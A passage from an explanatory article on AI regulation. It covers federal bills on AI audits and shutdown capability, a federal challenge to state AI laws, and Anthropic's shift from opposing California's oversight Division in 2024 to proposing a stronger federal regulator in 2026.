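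This proposal comes closest to restoring what California removed. The center would read audit results, report on them publicly and advise prosecutors, as the Division would have read and reported on certifications. It would also control who could be an auditor, a power the Division had in early versions of SB 1047 but lost in July 2024. The committee's summary mentions no power to stop a model.

Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the 23 July announcement quoted by Spangler. This requirement resembles SB 1047's shutdown rule.

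Federal action could also weaken the state offices. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". DIGIT is an obvious target if the task force acts, although a disclosure law is easier to defend than one that restricts what companies may build.

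### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic asked California to abolish the Division in a 2024 letter, but by 2026 it was calling for a much stronger regulator. In a June essay quoted by the California committee, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the risks were now "clearly here" and proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a computing threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

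Anthropic published a framework alongside the essay, under which evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and be largely free to publish their conclusions. It also suggested exploring licenses and government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they assessed.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was more cautious. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no license and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates criticized the bill as too weak. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The court test is closer to Anthropic's 2024 request to California than to the essay's comparison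 with aircraft. In that request, Anthropic wanted enforcement before harm limited largely to imminent catastrophes and breaches of a company's own protocol.

Amodei again went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay that proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

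Anthropic's earlier statements partly anticipated this change. In March 2024 it wrote that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew what the tests should be. That August it thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and Amodei's June 2026 essay came 22 months later. By then agents could do far more on their own than the models of 2024, and the evaluators Anthropic wanted the law to rely on had gained experience. Its 2024 letter was also about a state office, while the 2026 proposals are mostly federal.

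Anthropic's 2024 argument that the Division would lack firsthand experience of frontier models is harder to reconcile with the new position. A federal agency with power to block those models would start with the same weakness and could do far more damage with a wrong decision. Outside evaluators could do much of the testing, but officials would still have to decide whether a result justified stopping a company's product. Aviation is an imperfect model because the FAA has long relied on manufacturers' own employees for much of its certification work, a practice severely criticized after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. If an office like the Division had been reading filings since 2025, the government would already have some of the people it now needs.

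Sacks's charge has some basis. A company that drafts the bill regulating it can shape the details in its favor, overriding state laws would remove supervisors that Anthropic did not design, and outside testing costs a large company proportionally less than a newer rival that has just crossed the threshold. But capture usually means getting a regulator to go easy on the companies it supervises, and the waiting period in Amodei's November plan would slow the companies closest to automating their own research, including Anthropic. The charge fits the weaker October draft better.
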